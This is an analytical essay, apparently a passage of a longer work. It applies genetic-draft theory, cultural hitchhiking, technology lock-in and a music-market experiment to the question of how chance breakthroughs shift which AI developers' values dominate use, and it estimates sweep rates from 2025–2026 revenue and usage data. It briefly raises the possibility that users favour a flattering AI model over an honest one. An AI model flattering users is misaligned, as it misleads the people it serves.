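In most species with between ten thousand and ten million members, draft has less effect than drift. Their predicted diversity is only moderately lower than under drift alone, and remains well above what biologists observe. Humans are in this range, and studies of human DNA have found that selection on neighbouring sites has a relatively weak effect. In species with more than a trillion members, sweeps bring the predicted diversity down to realistic levels. But this is correct only if biologists have underestimated how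 diverse fruit flies would be without selection by several orders of magnitude.

Assuming stronger selection doesn't make the theory fit the data. When Buffalo made both kinds of selection ten times stronger, the model predicted much too little diversity in the most abundant species. This assumption would also require the rarer species to experience selection ten times stronger than the fly does, which Buffalo considers implausible.

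One result does favour Gillespie's view. In a set of 136 species, the more abundant ones tended to have less recombination, so each sweep should affect more of the genome. Buffalo included this effect in the calculation, but the predictions still did not match observed genetic diversity.

The calculation treats selection and recombination as uniform along the genome. This simplification matters little for the fly, where the calculation predicts an 85% loss of diversity and a more detailed estimate gives 77%. The calculation also leaves out selection that keeps changing direction and episodes of selection that kill a large part of a population, either of which could lower diversity further. Some form of selection may therefore still help to solve the paradox, but the kind of recurrent sweeps Gillespie described look insufficient.

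In *Half a Century of Controversy*, a review of the wider dispute over chance and selection in molecular evolution, Galtier (2024) finds convincing evidence that selection reduces diversity at neighbouring sites, especially in large populations. He suggests that this may explain why diversity never becomes extremely high. He also notes that recent studies offer other explanations for the correlation between recombination and diversity, on which the forty-species comparison relied. Past changes in population size often leave the same traces as selection. Researchers are now trying to work out how much each process contributes, and they have not settled how much is due to draft.

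### Theory for tightly linked genomes

The theory of genetic draft fits living populations better where recombination is rare. Neher notes that in most species that always reproduce sexually, sweeps rarely cover more than a few percent of the total length over which recombination acts. But in a bacterium that divides without exchanging DNA, every variant in the genome is linked to every other.

Neher and Shraiman simulated 16,000 individuals to examine how rare recombination affects selection. They followed helpful and harmful mutations with effects of up to 0.5% per generation. Under drift alone, a mutation with a 0.5% advantage would be about 160 times as likely to reach fixation as a neutral one. But when recombination was rare compared with the spread in fitness, both helpful and harmful mutations reached fixation about as often as neutral ones.

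Selection still works on mutations whose effects exceed a threshold. This threshold depends strongly on the ratio of recombination to the spread in fitness but only weakly on population size. More recombination therefore helps selection separate good mutations from bad ones far more than a larger population does.

Neher and Shraiman based their model on HIV, which evolves quickly inside an infected person as it escapes one immune response after another. Two HIV genomes can recombine into a new variety only if two different viruses infect the same cell, which happens in at most about 10% of infected cells. HIV therefore has little effective recombination, and its population is very large. Draft should be strong under these conditions.

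The frequencies of genetic variants in HIV provide a test of whether drift or draft dominates. If drift dominates, there should be about ten times as many neutral variants with frequencies near 1% as near 10%, comparing bands of equal width. If draft dominates, there should be about a hundred times as many. Neher and Shraiman found that HIV data agreed with the prediction for draft. This evidence comes from a natural population, but it is indirect because nobody observed the individual sweeps.

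For organisms that never recombine, Kosheleva and Desai calculated how long a mutation's own effect matters before its fate depends only on which further mutations its carriers acquire.

Each time a new leading group forms, the change in the mutation's frequency, x, has mean zero and variance x(1 − x)/q, where q is the number of advantageous mutations by which the leaders exceed the average individual. With q = 1, this is the variance of a complete sweep in Gillespie's model. A larger q makes each change smaller.

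In a population of a billion, with a benefit of 1% per mutation and one advantageous mutation per 100,000 births, the formulas predict that a mutation's own effect stops influencing its fate after about 1,700 generations. A mutation with a frequency of 10% by then has about a 10% chance of fixation, whether it is helpful, neutral or harmful. Without competing mutations, a helpful mutation that had reached 10% would be almost certain to reach fixation. A mutation's effect still matters, because a helpful one is more likely to reach 10%.

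### Experiments with yeast and bacteria

In the laboratory, biologists can start many populations under the same conditions and watch which mutations spread. Lang, Rice and colleagues (2013) followed 40 populations of baker's yeast for 1,000 generations in *Pervasive Genetic Hitchhiking and Clonal Interference in 40 Evolving Yeast Populations*. They sequenced DNA from each population at many points to track the frequencies of mutations.

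Mutations commonly rose in frequency together, in groups called cohorts. Helpful mutations often rose alongside other mutations with no obvious benefit, as hitchhiking predicts. Several cohorts often competed at once, so a helpful mutation could lose to a faster-growing cohort. Biologists call this competition clonal interference.

Lang and colleagues concluded that the outcome depended on a balance between these chance effects and ordinary selection. Demonstrably beneficial mutations appeared repeatedly, which was evidence of selection. Chance influenced which other mutations accompanied them and which of several good cohorts won.

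According to Desai, who co-authored the study, the sequencing identified only mutations that reached a frequency of at least about 10% at some point. Later experiments attached DNA barcodes to yeast lineages, which made much smaller groups visible. They revealed hitchhiking and interference at low frequencies too, so competition was often under way before the earlier method could have detected it.

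A thousand generations might cover only a burst of adaptation to a new environment, in which case draft would fade as advantageous mutations ran out. The longest-running evidence comes from twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* kept in a constant laboratory environment for decades. Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, sequenced samples taken every 500 generations and tracked more than 33,000 mutations.

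The bacteria were still adapting at the end of the study. In *New discovery challenges long-held evolutionary theory* (2017), a news report on the study, McDonald suggested that they may never stop, because they change their own surroundings as they evolve, which creates new opportunities for selection. Sweeps can therefore continue even in a steady environment.

Evolution in these organisms is still partly repeatable. Neher describes an experiment in which biologists selected more than a hundred *E. coli* populations for heat tolerance. Thousands of DNA sites could contribute to the adaptation, yet the mutations in separate populations often affected the same genes and biological pathways. The function that a mutation altered was much easier to predict than the exact mutation, which was hard to predict.

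Yeast can reproduce with or without sex, so biologists have also changed the amount of recombination directly. Sexual populations adapted faster, and selection separated beneficial mutations from harmful ones more efficiently in them. This is stronger evidence about linkage than a comparison between species, which differ in many other ways.

Gillespie's theory is therefore secure where linkage is tight. When organisms pass on their genomes whole or nearly whole, draft does occur and can carry neutral and even harmful variants to high frequency. But the theory falls short as a general explanation of why abundant species have so little genetic diversity.

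The argument about AI values uses only the part of the theory about tight linkage, but it still depends on how large and frequent the sweeps are.

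## Compare cases where chance shaped what a culture adopted

People, like bacteria, can pass on useless traits along with useful ones. *Five clarifications about cultural evolution* (2013) gives the example of MSG, a flavouring that some cooks add to Chinese food. Diners choose the food and get the MSG with it, so the habit of eating MSG can spread even if it harms them.

### Farming and the cultures that travelled with it

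Farming began independently in eight to ten parts of the world and spread from each. The early farmers also had languages and customs that did not improve their harvests. Ackland, Signitzer and colleagues (2007), in *Cultural hitchhiking on the wave of advance of beneficial technologies*, modelled how far such traits would spread with farming.

Their model builds on an equation for the spread of an advantageous gene:

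∂n/∂t = D∇²n + (1/τ)n(1 − n).

Here n is the local population as a fraction of the largest population the land can feed, D measures how much people move around, and τ is the time a small population takes to grow 2.7-fold. The first term describes people moving from crowded places to emptier ones, and the second describes each local population growing until the land is full. Together they produce a front that advances at a speed of 2√(D/τ). Archaeological dates suggest that farming spread across Europe at about one kilometre a year.

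Ackland and colleagues divided the population into the original farmers, the hunter-gatherers already living in the area, and converts, who take up farming but keep their own culture. Hunter-gatherers convert when they meet people who farm. Where farmers and converts live side by side, the larger group gradually absorbs the smaller one.

Whether the farmers' language spreads depends on a race between conversion and population growth. Cohen and Ackland (2012), in *Boundaries between Ancient Cultures*, showed that as long as hunter-gatherers are plentiful, the ratio of converts to original farmers is

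e^(γt) − 1,

where γ measures how readily people convert. If γ is 0.001 per year, the converts need about 690 years to catch up. On fertile land they don't have that long. Farming supports so many more people than hunting that the farmers soon fill the land, and the hunter-gatherers disappear, partly by converting and partly by losing their territory. The supply of new converts then ends while they are still a minority, and the farmers absorb them. The farmers' language has spread with farming, whatever its qualities as a language.

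The converts win if conversion is fast enough and farming is not too much more productive than hunting. Farming then keeps spreading, but the people who spread it speak the local language. Poor land can have a similar effect. The farmers' advance stalls at its edge until the population behind the front rises steeply enough to push on. Meanwhile, the hunter-gatherers on the poor land may learn to farm, become more numerous and hold their ground, which creates a lasting boundary between two cultures that both farm. Where the land is too poor for any farming, the technology stops spreading as well.

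In the simulation of Europe, such a boundary ran from southwest to northeast. The simulation did not reproduce the faster spread along the Rhine and Danube, or early farming on islands and coasts. Cohen and Ackland took these mismatches as evidence that waterways mattered.

Ancient DNA has since shown that farming spread through Europe mainly with people of Anatolian descent, as *A three-population wave-of-advance model for the European early Neolithic* reports. In the simulations in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, hunter-gatherers who learned to farm likewise played only a minimal role. The farmers' other traits should therefore have travelled far with them. In southern Africa, by contrast, herding spread mainly because hunter-gatherers took it up, according to *Cultural Diffusion Was the Main Driving Mechanism of the Neolithic Transition*,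 so the herders' other customs should have travelled less far with it.

In a later simulation study, summarized by the University of Cambridge (2024), groups were more likely to keep their own customs when they could easily copy another group's new way of getting food. If the farming model applies to AI, the larger a breakthrough's advantage, the faster rivals must copy it to keep their own values in use.

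A trait that spreads by hitchhiking may not stay common. *Cultural linkage* describes simulations in which a useful variant typically rose to about 90% of the population. A neutral variant associated with it often reached a majority too, but drift and new inventions then reduced its share.

This case differs from draft because it involves only one sweep. Chance may decide which culture farms first, but after that the model's outcome depends on the land, people's movements and the rate of conversion. Draft would require one useful technology after another to spread through the same region from different starting points. India may have come closer, with two sweeps, but that is still too few to estimate a rate. Cohen and Ackland cite the archaeologist Colin Renfrew's proposal that farming brought Dravidian languages there and a later expansion brought Indo-European ones.

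### Early luck and increasing returns

The economist W. Brian Arthur described how a technology can win by chance, without any breakthrough. He considered technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. For example, a track gauge is more valuable to a railway if more connecting lines use it, as the survey *Path Dependence* points out. Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed that random early events can then commit an economy to a technology that is not necessarily the most efficient.

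Suppose two technologies, A and B, start with no users. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses once. Half are A-fans and half are B-fans. Before anyone has adopted either technology, each type values them as follows.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| A-fan | 10 | 7.5 |
| B-fan | 5 | 11.5 |
| Average | 7.5 | 9.5 |

Each earlier user of a technology adds 1 to its value for everybody. If all later users end up with the same technology, they will be better off on average with B.

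At first, A-fans choose A and B-fans choose B, so A's lead rises or falls by one with equal probability. But a B-fan prefers B by 6.5, so will choose A once A is seven users ahead. An A-fan will choose B once B is three users ahead. After either point, every newcomer makes the same choice and the lead keeps growing, which Arthur called lock-in.

The odds follow from the fact that A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one until lock-in. Its expected value at lock-in must therefore equal its starting value, zero. If p is the probability that A wins, then

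7p − 3(1 − p) = 0,

so p = 0.3. The technology that is worse on average wins 30% of the time, and lock-in takes an average of only 21 arrivals. If the first three people all happen to be A-fans, A's chance doubles to 60%.

Merit, meaning what users like, still affects these odds. If B-fans make up 60% of arrivals instead of half, A's chance of winning falls from 30% to about 4%. This modest difference in preferences has a large effect because it influences every arrival before lock-in.

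Without increasing returns, an early lead would not attract more adopters. In the original example, each technology would approach half the market, whatever the order of arrival. In an earlier version of the work, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) emphasised that increasing returns can stop small events from averaging out in this way.

Arthur also argued that standard taxes and subsidies may not easily reverse lock-in. In the example, a discount of just over 0.5 on B would win back the next user who prefers B when A is seven users ahead, but the discount must exceed 93.5 when A is 100 users ahead.

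Whether markets have locked in worse technologies is disputed. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a guide to the mathematics, cites the QWERTY keyboard and VHS video recorders as cases where this happened. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) notes that the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that neither technology was inferior.

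If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, chance may still have decided between two good options, but these markets did not settle on a worse technology. Their reply removes two of the best-known examples of a worse technology winning, but it does not refute Arthur's proof that this can happen under certain assumptions. To show that it did happen, a historian would need to measure a technology's quality separately from its success. The simple version of Arthur's model also leaves out firms that own the technologies. The owner of B would have good reason to offer discounts early, when small ones are enough to win adopters.

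Increasing returns make draft less likely, because draft requires a developer with few users to overtake the leader after a breakthrough. In Arthur's model, the leader's popularity makes this harder. When A is 100 users ahead, an improvement in B must be worth more than 93.5 to attract even a B-fan. If AI models became much more useful as more people used them, sweeps would be rarer, and early luck could make one developer's values permanent. Chance would then matter mostly at the start, rather than with every breakthrough as it does under draft.

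### A music market run many times

Historians see only one version of events, which makes it hard to say how much luck contributed to a success. Salganik, Dodds and Watts got around this by running the same market several times (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006). They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to any song, rate it and then download it for free.

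The researchers ran two experiments. In each, they randomly assigned about 1,400 people to an independent group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. People in these worlds also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads, and the worlds had no contact with one another.

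The experiments measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group, because listeners there couldn't see what others had downloaded. The experiments differed mainly in how prominently they showed download counts to the other groups. The table measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal shares and close to 1 if a single song gets nearly every download.

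| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7,149 | 7,192 |
| Order of songs in the eight worlds | random | most downloaded first |
| Chance that a participant in these worlds played the current top song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Inequality in the independent group | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Inequality in the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Seeing other people's choices made the successful songs more successful. It also made success harder to predict, because a song's share differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

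Salganik and Watts later calculated how well quality predicted success by adding up the differences between each song's predicted and actual share of downloads in a world. For Experiment 2, predicting the same share for every song would give a total error of 0.77. Using the shares from the independent group reduced the error to 0.65, a 16% improvement. In a third experiment, with 2,930 mostly older participants, the improvement was 38%. These participants played about twice as many songs, which may have kept good ones from going unnoticed.

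The 16% figure probably understates the influence of quality. Shares were much more equal in the independent group than in the eight worlds, so a forecast that copies the independent group's shares will get the size of the hits wrong even when it ranks the songs correctly, and one that adjusted for this could do better. Songs that tended to do well in Experiment 1 also tended to do well in Experiment 2, which had similar participants. When Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over the eight worlds, the averages from the two experiments had a correlation of 0.93.

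Merit can shift the odds without deciding the outcome. We can measure how much it shifts them by averaging results over many parallel worlds, and how much is left to chance by looking at how results vary between worlds. For example, the better of two songs might average 6% of downloads over the eight worlds and the worse one 3%, yet the worse one might still get more downloads in three of them.

In this experiment, a song's quality means only how much an audience likes it. Salganik and Watts prefer the word "appeal", and a song's appeal changed with the audience. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of Experiment 2, but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds with older listeners. A similar experiment with AI models would measure which values users like, and users might like a flattering model more than an honest one.

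The worlds in the experiment diverged because people copied one another, which magnified small early differences. There were no sweeps, since no band released a better song halfway through and no song carried another along with it. Copying could also make the AI market unpredictable if people chose the models their colleagues used, so unpredictability would be weak evidence of draft. The timing of changes would be more informative. Under draft, large shifts in use should follow soon after one developer gains a capability that its rivals lack, whereas copying can make a popular model more popular even when it has no such advantage.

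## Define and count sweeps in AI use

In this application of Gillespie's model to AI, the population is all AI use, a copy is one unit of that use, and a sweep is a lasting shift of use towards the developer behind a breakthrough. Doing the same work much more cheaply counts as a breakthrough, because it attracts people for a reason unrelated to the AI's values.

### What to count

AI use can be measured in at least four units, including users, tokens and spending. A count of users gives the same weight to someone who asks for a recipe once a week and to a programmer who runs AI all day. A count of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, captures that difference, but it gives a token used to sort junk mail the same weight as one used to plan a merger. Spending gives more weight to work that customers will pay more for, but it also depends on what each developer charges.

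The best unit would probably be the decisions that people delegate to AI, since a model's values matter most when nobody checks its choices. Nobody seems to publish such a count, and tokens are a poor substitute. Economists at Ramp, which handles card payments and other spending for businesses, reasoned that AI working by itself would keep working at weekends. But Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that Sunday's share of business tokens fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card purchases. The economists concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI work.

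A sweep does not require anyone to leave a rival. If rivals' use grows by a factor g while total use grows by a factor G, rivals' combined share is multiplied by g/G, so

y = 1 − g/G.

For example, if rivals' use doubles while total use quadruples, y is 0.5, because the rivals have lost half their share even though their use has grown.

The shift also has to last. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) analysed OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many companies' models. It found that people take up a new model quickly and that its use stabilises within weeks. A shift that lasts several months is therefore probably not due to curiosity alone.

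Several successes in a row by one developer should count as a single sweep if its values stay the same, because the successes all spread one set of values. Treating them as separate random draws would exaggerate how often chance can change which values spread.

### Where breakthroughs arise

The main change from Gillespie's model is that AI breakthroughs come from a few laboratories instead of occurring on random units of use. A laboratory's chance of making the next breakthrough depends on its research capacity, meaning its researchers, data and computing power.

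That chance equals the developer's share of use only if sales pay for all research, in proportion. Suppose instead that current sales pay for a fraction a of the industry's research, while investors and other businesses pay for the rest. If a developer has a share x of use and a share c of this outside funding, its chance of the next breakthrough is roughly

p = ax + (1 − a)c,

and its expected change in share, y(p − x), becomes

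y(1 − a)(c − x).

The expected change in a developer's share of use is zero when a = 1, as in Gillespie's model. When a is smaller, use tends to move towards developers whose share of outside funding is larger than their share of use. For example, if a = 0.5, a developer with 5% of use and 30% of outside funding has a 17.5% chance of making the next breakthrough. If y is also 0.5, it can expect to gain about six percentage points of use.

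Meta is an example of a developer with a small x and a large c. It makes no money directly from its models, but in October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, its first model to match the best from other leading developers (Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*). Only 6.3% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, that month, but Ramp's economist credits it with an "immense compute advantage" (Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

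Sales do matter. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases by autumn 2026, nearly all for computing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). It could hardly have made such commitments without fast-growing sales. But the commitments were about eleven times its annual sales at the time, so they depend mostly on sales it has yet to make. The value of a is therefore between zero and one, and there seems to be no published estimate of it. Whether a developer's values also affect its chance of a breakthrough is a separate question.

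### How long a sweep matters

Each sweep leaves earlier ones with a fraction 1 − y of their influence. The latest sweep therefore sets a fraction y of the current mix of values, the one before it y(1 − y), and the third most recent y(1 − y)².

| Sweep size y | Latest sweep | Second latest | Third latest | Everything earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 24% | 9.6% | 6.4% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 21% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
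| 0.1 | 10% | 9% | 8.1% | 72.9% |

With y = 0.6, the last three innovators account for almost the whole mix. With y = 0.1, the latest innovator has only slightly more influence than the one before, and it takes between six and seven sweeps to replace half the mix.

If one developer makes several of the recent breakthroughs, its weights add up. In the four-developer example, C ended with 64% of use after its breakthrough. Its own sweep supplied 60%, and the other 4% remained from its original quarter of the market after two sweeps.

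The weights also give the probability that two randomly chosen units of use got their values from the same sweep. After a long series of sweeps, this probability is y/(2 − y), which is 43% when y = 0.6 and 5% when y = 0.1. So unless y is large, chance would produce a blend of many developers' values, which should change more gradually.

### Changes of leader

It is easiest to count how often a new model becomes the most capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped this index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023 (Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026)). Since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, no lead has lasted much more than three months. The lead changed 17 times by about the end of June 2026, or roughly seven times a year, and a typical model stayed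 on top for seven weeks (The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*).

Seven changes a year is probably too high even as a count of breakthroughs. Some new leading models beat the old one by very little. The index also ranks models, not companies, so a developer that improves on its own leading model adds to the count without overtaking a competitor.

A model that leads an index may not gain much use either. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* called it the best model ever to reach the market. A month later, Fable 5 had only 6% of tokens in Ramp's business data. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculated that about 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter went to models below the state of the art.

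Cheaper models are often good enough for the task. Between early August and September 2026, frontier models, the most capable ones on sale, fell from about 53% to 45% of business usage in Ramp's data (Fortune (2026)). They still accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, by Kharazian's count, so the best models count for more when use is measured by spending than by tokens.

Some software teams switch models very quickly. Vercel, a web hosting company, runs a gateway that gives programmers access to many models. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) reports Vercel's finding that teams adopt new models within days and that a model's use has a half-life of about six weeks. But Anthropic made all four models that TechRadar lists as the most widely used. A team that replaces Claude Haiku 4.5 with Haiku 5.5 shortens the measured half-life without changing Anthropic's share. Even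 Claude Opus 5.5, the top model by spending in October, had just over 14% of the total.

Switching takes longer in applications that customers or staff already rely on. In an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, 47% said their company had replaced the model in such an application within the past year. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% needed more than a month (Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*). If the lead changes every seven weeks, many companies could barely finish moving to one leader before the next appeared, so it makes sense for them to skip most changes. The survey suggests that about half made no swap during the year, although the lead probably changed several times.

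### Revenue

Revenue is a better measure of how much use has shifted. AI companies often publish a run rate, which is usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve. Anthropic reported a run rate of about $1 billion at the start of 2025, and OpenAI reported about $6 billion for 2024, so Anthropic had about 14% of their combined total.

By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). Estimates for OpenAI ranged from $40 billion in August to $70 billion in September. Anthropic's part of the total had thus risen to 62% or 48%, depending on which figure is right. Since it started from 14%, the corresponding sweep size is

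y = (0.62 − 0.14)/(1 − 0.14) ≈ 0.56

with the lower OpenAI figure, and about 0.4 with the higher one. Either would be a large sweep, spread over some eighteen months.

In October, news reports corrected the $70 billion figure. OpenAI's run rate at the end of September was about $50 billion by its own accounting. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that OpenAI and Anthropic record sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Claude, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. According to Mills's unnamed sources, the $70 billion was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method.

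Another explanation, from Business Today, is that investors took $40 billion as OpenAI's run rate in August, heard that revenue had grown by 70%, and added that growth to the $40 billion. If so, $70 billion doesn't measure anything, and the estimate of 0.4 has no basis. If Mills is right, $70 billion is the fairer figure to compare with Anthropic's.

Newer figures give similar results. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to its filing with the US securities regulator. OpenAI's was still about $50 billion at the end of November (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026)). Anthropic's share of the two companies' total is then 62%, and y is 0.55. With the $70 billion figure for OpenAI, the share is 54% and y is 0.46.

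OpenAI's run rate grew about eightfold during this period while the combined total grew about nineteenfold, so y is again about 0.55 (1 − 8.3/18.7). Most of the shift could have come from new spending, with few customers leaving OpenAI.

These run rates are all unaudited, some came from unnamed sources, and their dates differ by up to three months. *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) mentions the criticism that multiplying one month by twelve can mislead when sales are changing fast. Anthropic's latest figure followed an unusually large one-month jump, and Anthropic warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, 2026).

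Actual sales are a useful check. OpenAI earned nearly $3 for every dollar that Anthropic earned in 2025, so Anthropic had about 26% of their combined revenue. Anthropic then earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*). It had earned $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, and OpenAI expected $35 billion for the whole of 2026, according to Freedom Bunker. If Anthropic's sales continue at October's pace, it will end the year with about $53 billion, or 60% of the two companies' revenue. A rise from 26% to 60% in one year gives a y of about 0.47. Using actual sales avoids most of the problems with run rates, but the two companies still count partner sales differently.

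The revenue figures cover only two companies. They omit Google and Meta, which support their AI with other businesses, and open models, which anyone can download and run. Revenue also doesn't show why customers moved. According to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*, the coding tool Claude Code and the models behind it apparently drove much of Anthropic's growth in early 2026. That fits the definition of a sweep, but Anthropic's sales efforts and its focus on businesses may have contributed too.

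### Users

User counts show no comparable shift. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in late 2026. Earlier that year, when Anthropic's revenue was already rising fast, ChatGPT had around 79% of the market, Google's Gemini 12% and Claude under 1% (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Three Strategic Bets on AI’s Future*). If every user counted equally, Anthropic's breakthrough in coding would hardly have changed the mix of values.

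Cohen and colleagues also found that every major launch they tracked coincided with growth in the whole market. Claude and ChatGPT each gained users when the other's developer released a model. They conclude that developers are not competing for a fixed number of users. A sweep could still happen if one developer grew much faster than the rest, but among ordinary users none had done so at ChatGPT's expense.

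People who pay for AI themselves are easier to track. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) examined card payments by US consumers up to April 2026. By then, 2.4% of consumers paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic. Only 20% to 45% of a provider's paying customers were still paying it a year later, and switching rose around major model releases.

Many consumers can therefore switch services, and new releases prompt some of them to do so. Egan and colleagues estimate that people care much more about having some AI service than about which company provides it. One developer with a large and lasting advantage might therefore win most of the market quickly. This hasn't happened, partly because the best models have become more alike. Their convergence has opposite effects on y. Customers treat similar products as substitutes, so even a small advantage can attract them,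 but large advantages become rarer.

Nordqvist (2026) cautions in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that the card data leave out everyone who uses AI for free or through an employer. People who cancelled a subscription may also have stopped using AI or gone back to a free version of the same product. The retention figures therefore set only a loose upper limit on how many consumers changed developers.

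### Businesses

The clearest evidence of sweeps comes from businesses. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the proportion of firms in Ramp's data that paid Anthropic rose from 16.6% to 44.8%, while the proportion that paid OpenAI was 40.6% in both months. If we count a firm once for each of the two companies it pays, Anthropic's share of the total rose from 29% to 52%, a y of about 0.33 in a year.

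Many firms added a second supplier. Only 56.8% of firms paid for any AI in October 2026, but the shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%. At least 28.6% of firms must have paid both, which is half of the firms that paid for AI. A firm with both can change its mix of values by sending more work to one of them, and a count of customers would not show the change.

Long contracts could slow such changes, but they don't seem to have locked in much spending so far. Customers have more bargaining power in the deals that Ramp's economists have heard about (Ramp Economics Lab, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*).

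Another set of business data shows a sweep in the opposite direction. OpenRouter analysed about 120,000 companies, many of them young AI firms, that use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools. Anthropic had three-quarters of their spending at the start of 2026 and about half in September. OpenAI's rise from 25% to 50% in about eight months gives a y of one third. The Hindustan Times links the recovery to cheaper models OpenAI released that summer, when companies were trying to control costs.

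This shift may not have been general. In Ramp's data, businesses spent more on OpenAI than on Anthropic in mid-September for the first time since December, but Anthropic led again by the end of that week. Both datasets also overrepresent technology companies. It is also unclear how much OpenAI's lower prices reflected a technical advance. A developer that cuts prices by accepting losses can still spread its values, but the sweep then depends on its investors' willingness to fund those losses rather than on a technical advance.

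Spending is also very concentrated. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from firms, and that most of these are similar companies in technology, finance and technical services. They will probably want the same things at the same time, which makes large sweeps in spending more likely. The choices of a fairly small number of firms could also look like a shift in the whole economy.

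### A low and a high estimate

The low estimate comes from consumer use. Two developers have won a noticeable share of consumers since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Google's Gemini had about 12% of users by early 2026, and Anthropic had about a sixth of the people who paid either Anthropic or OpenAI. Counting each as one sweep gives a rate ρ of roughly 0.5 a year and a y of about 0.15. Even this rate may be too high, because Gemini's gains could owe more to Google's other products than to any breakthrough, and the true number of consumer sweeps might be zero.

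The high estimate comes from business spending, which had two large shifts between January 2025 and September 2026, or about one sweep a year. The first was towards Anthropic, with a y of about 0.5, and the second was back towards OpenAI, with a y of about 0.33. The estimate is generous because it uses 0.5 for both shifts and counts the second, which appeared clearly only among OpenRouter's customers.

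If sweeps arrive at random at a constant average rate of ρ per year, and each replaces a fraction y of the mix, the fraction that no sweep has replaced after t years is on average e^(−ρyt). Under Gillespie's rule, where a variant's chance of being carried by a sweep equals its current share, the fraction of diversity that remains is on average e^(−ρy²t).

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
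| Sweeps per year, ρ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sweep size, y | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Part of the mix replaced in three years | 20% | 78% |
| Diversity lost per year under Gillespie's rule | 1% | 22% |

On the low estimate, the mix of values in AI use would change slowly, and most of it would still reflect OpenAI's early success with ChatGPT. On the high estimate, breakthroughs would replace most of the mix every three years.

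Neither rate is precise, because each comes from only two events. Two sweeps in 21 months are consistent with a true average of anywhere from one every seven years to four a year. A rate of seven large sweeps a year, one for each change of leader on Epoch AI's index, is much harder to believe. With y = 0.5, it would replace about 97% of the mix in a year, and no measure of AI use has changed nearly that fast.

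## Check that values differ between developers and persist across releases

A sweep changes the values in use only if the winner's values differ from its rivals', and the change lasts only if the winner's later models keep them.

The first condition can be put in numbers. Take any trait that a test can score, such as how often a model gives in to a user who is wrong, and let V be the variance of that score across all AI use. Under Gillespie's rule, one sweep changes the average score by an amount whose square is, on average,

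y²V.

If half of all use scores 0 and half scores 1, V is 0.25, the same as x(1 − x) in the earlier formula. If every developer's models score the same, V is zero and a sweep of any size does not change the average.

### Differences between developers

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, by researchers at Anthropic, its fellowship programme, Thinking Machines Lab and Constellation. They drew random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had AI models write requests in which the two values in a pair conflicted. In one request, a user wants a thrilling story about 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 such requests, and another model rated from 0 to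 6 how strongly each answer favoured each of the two values.

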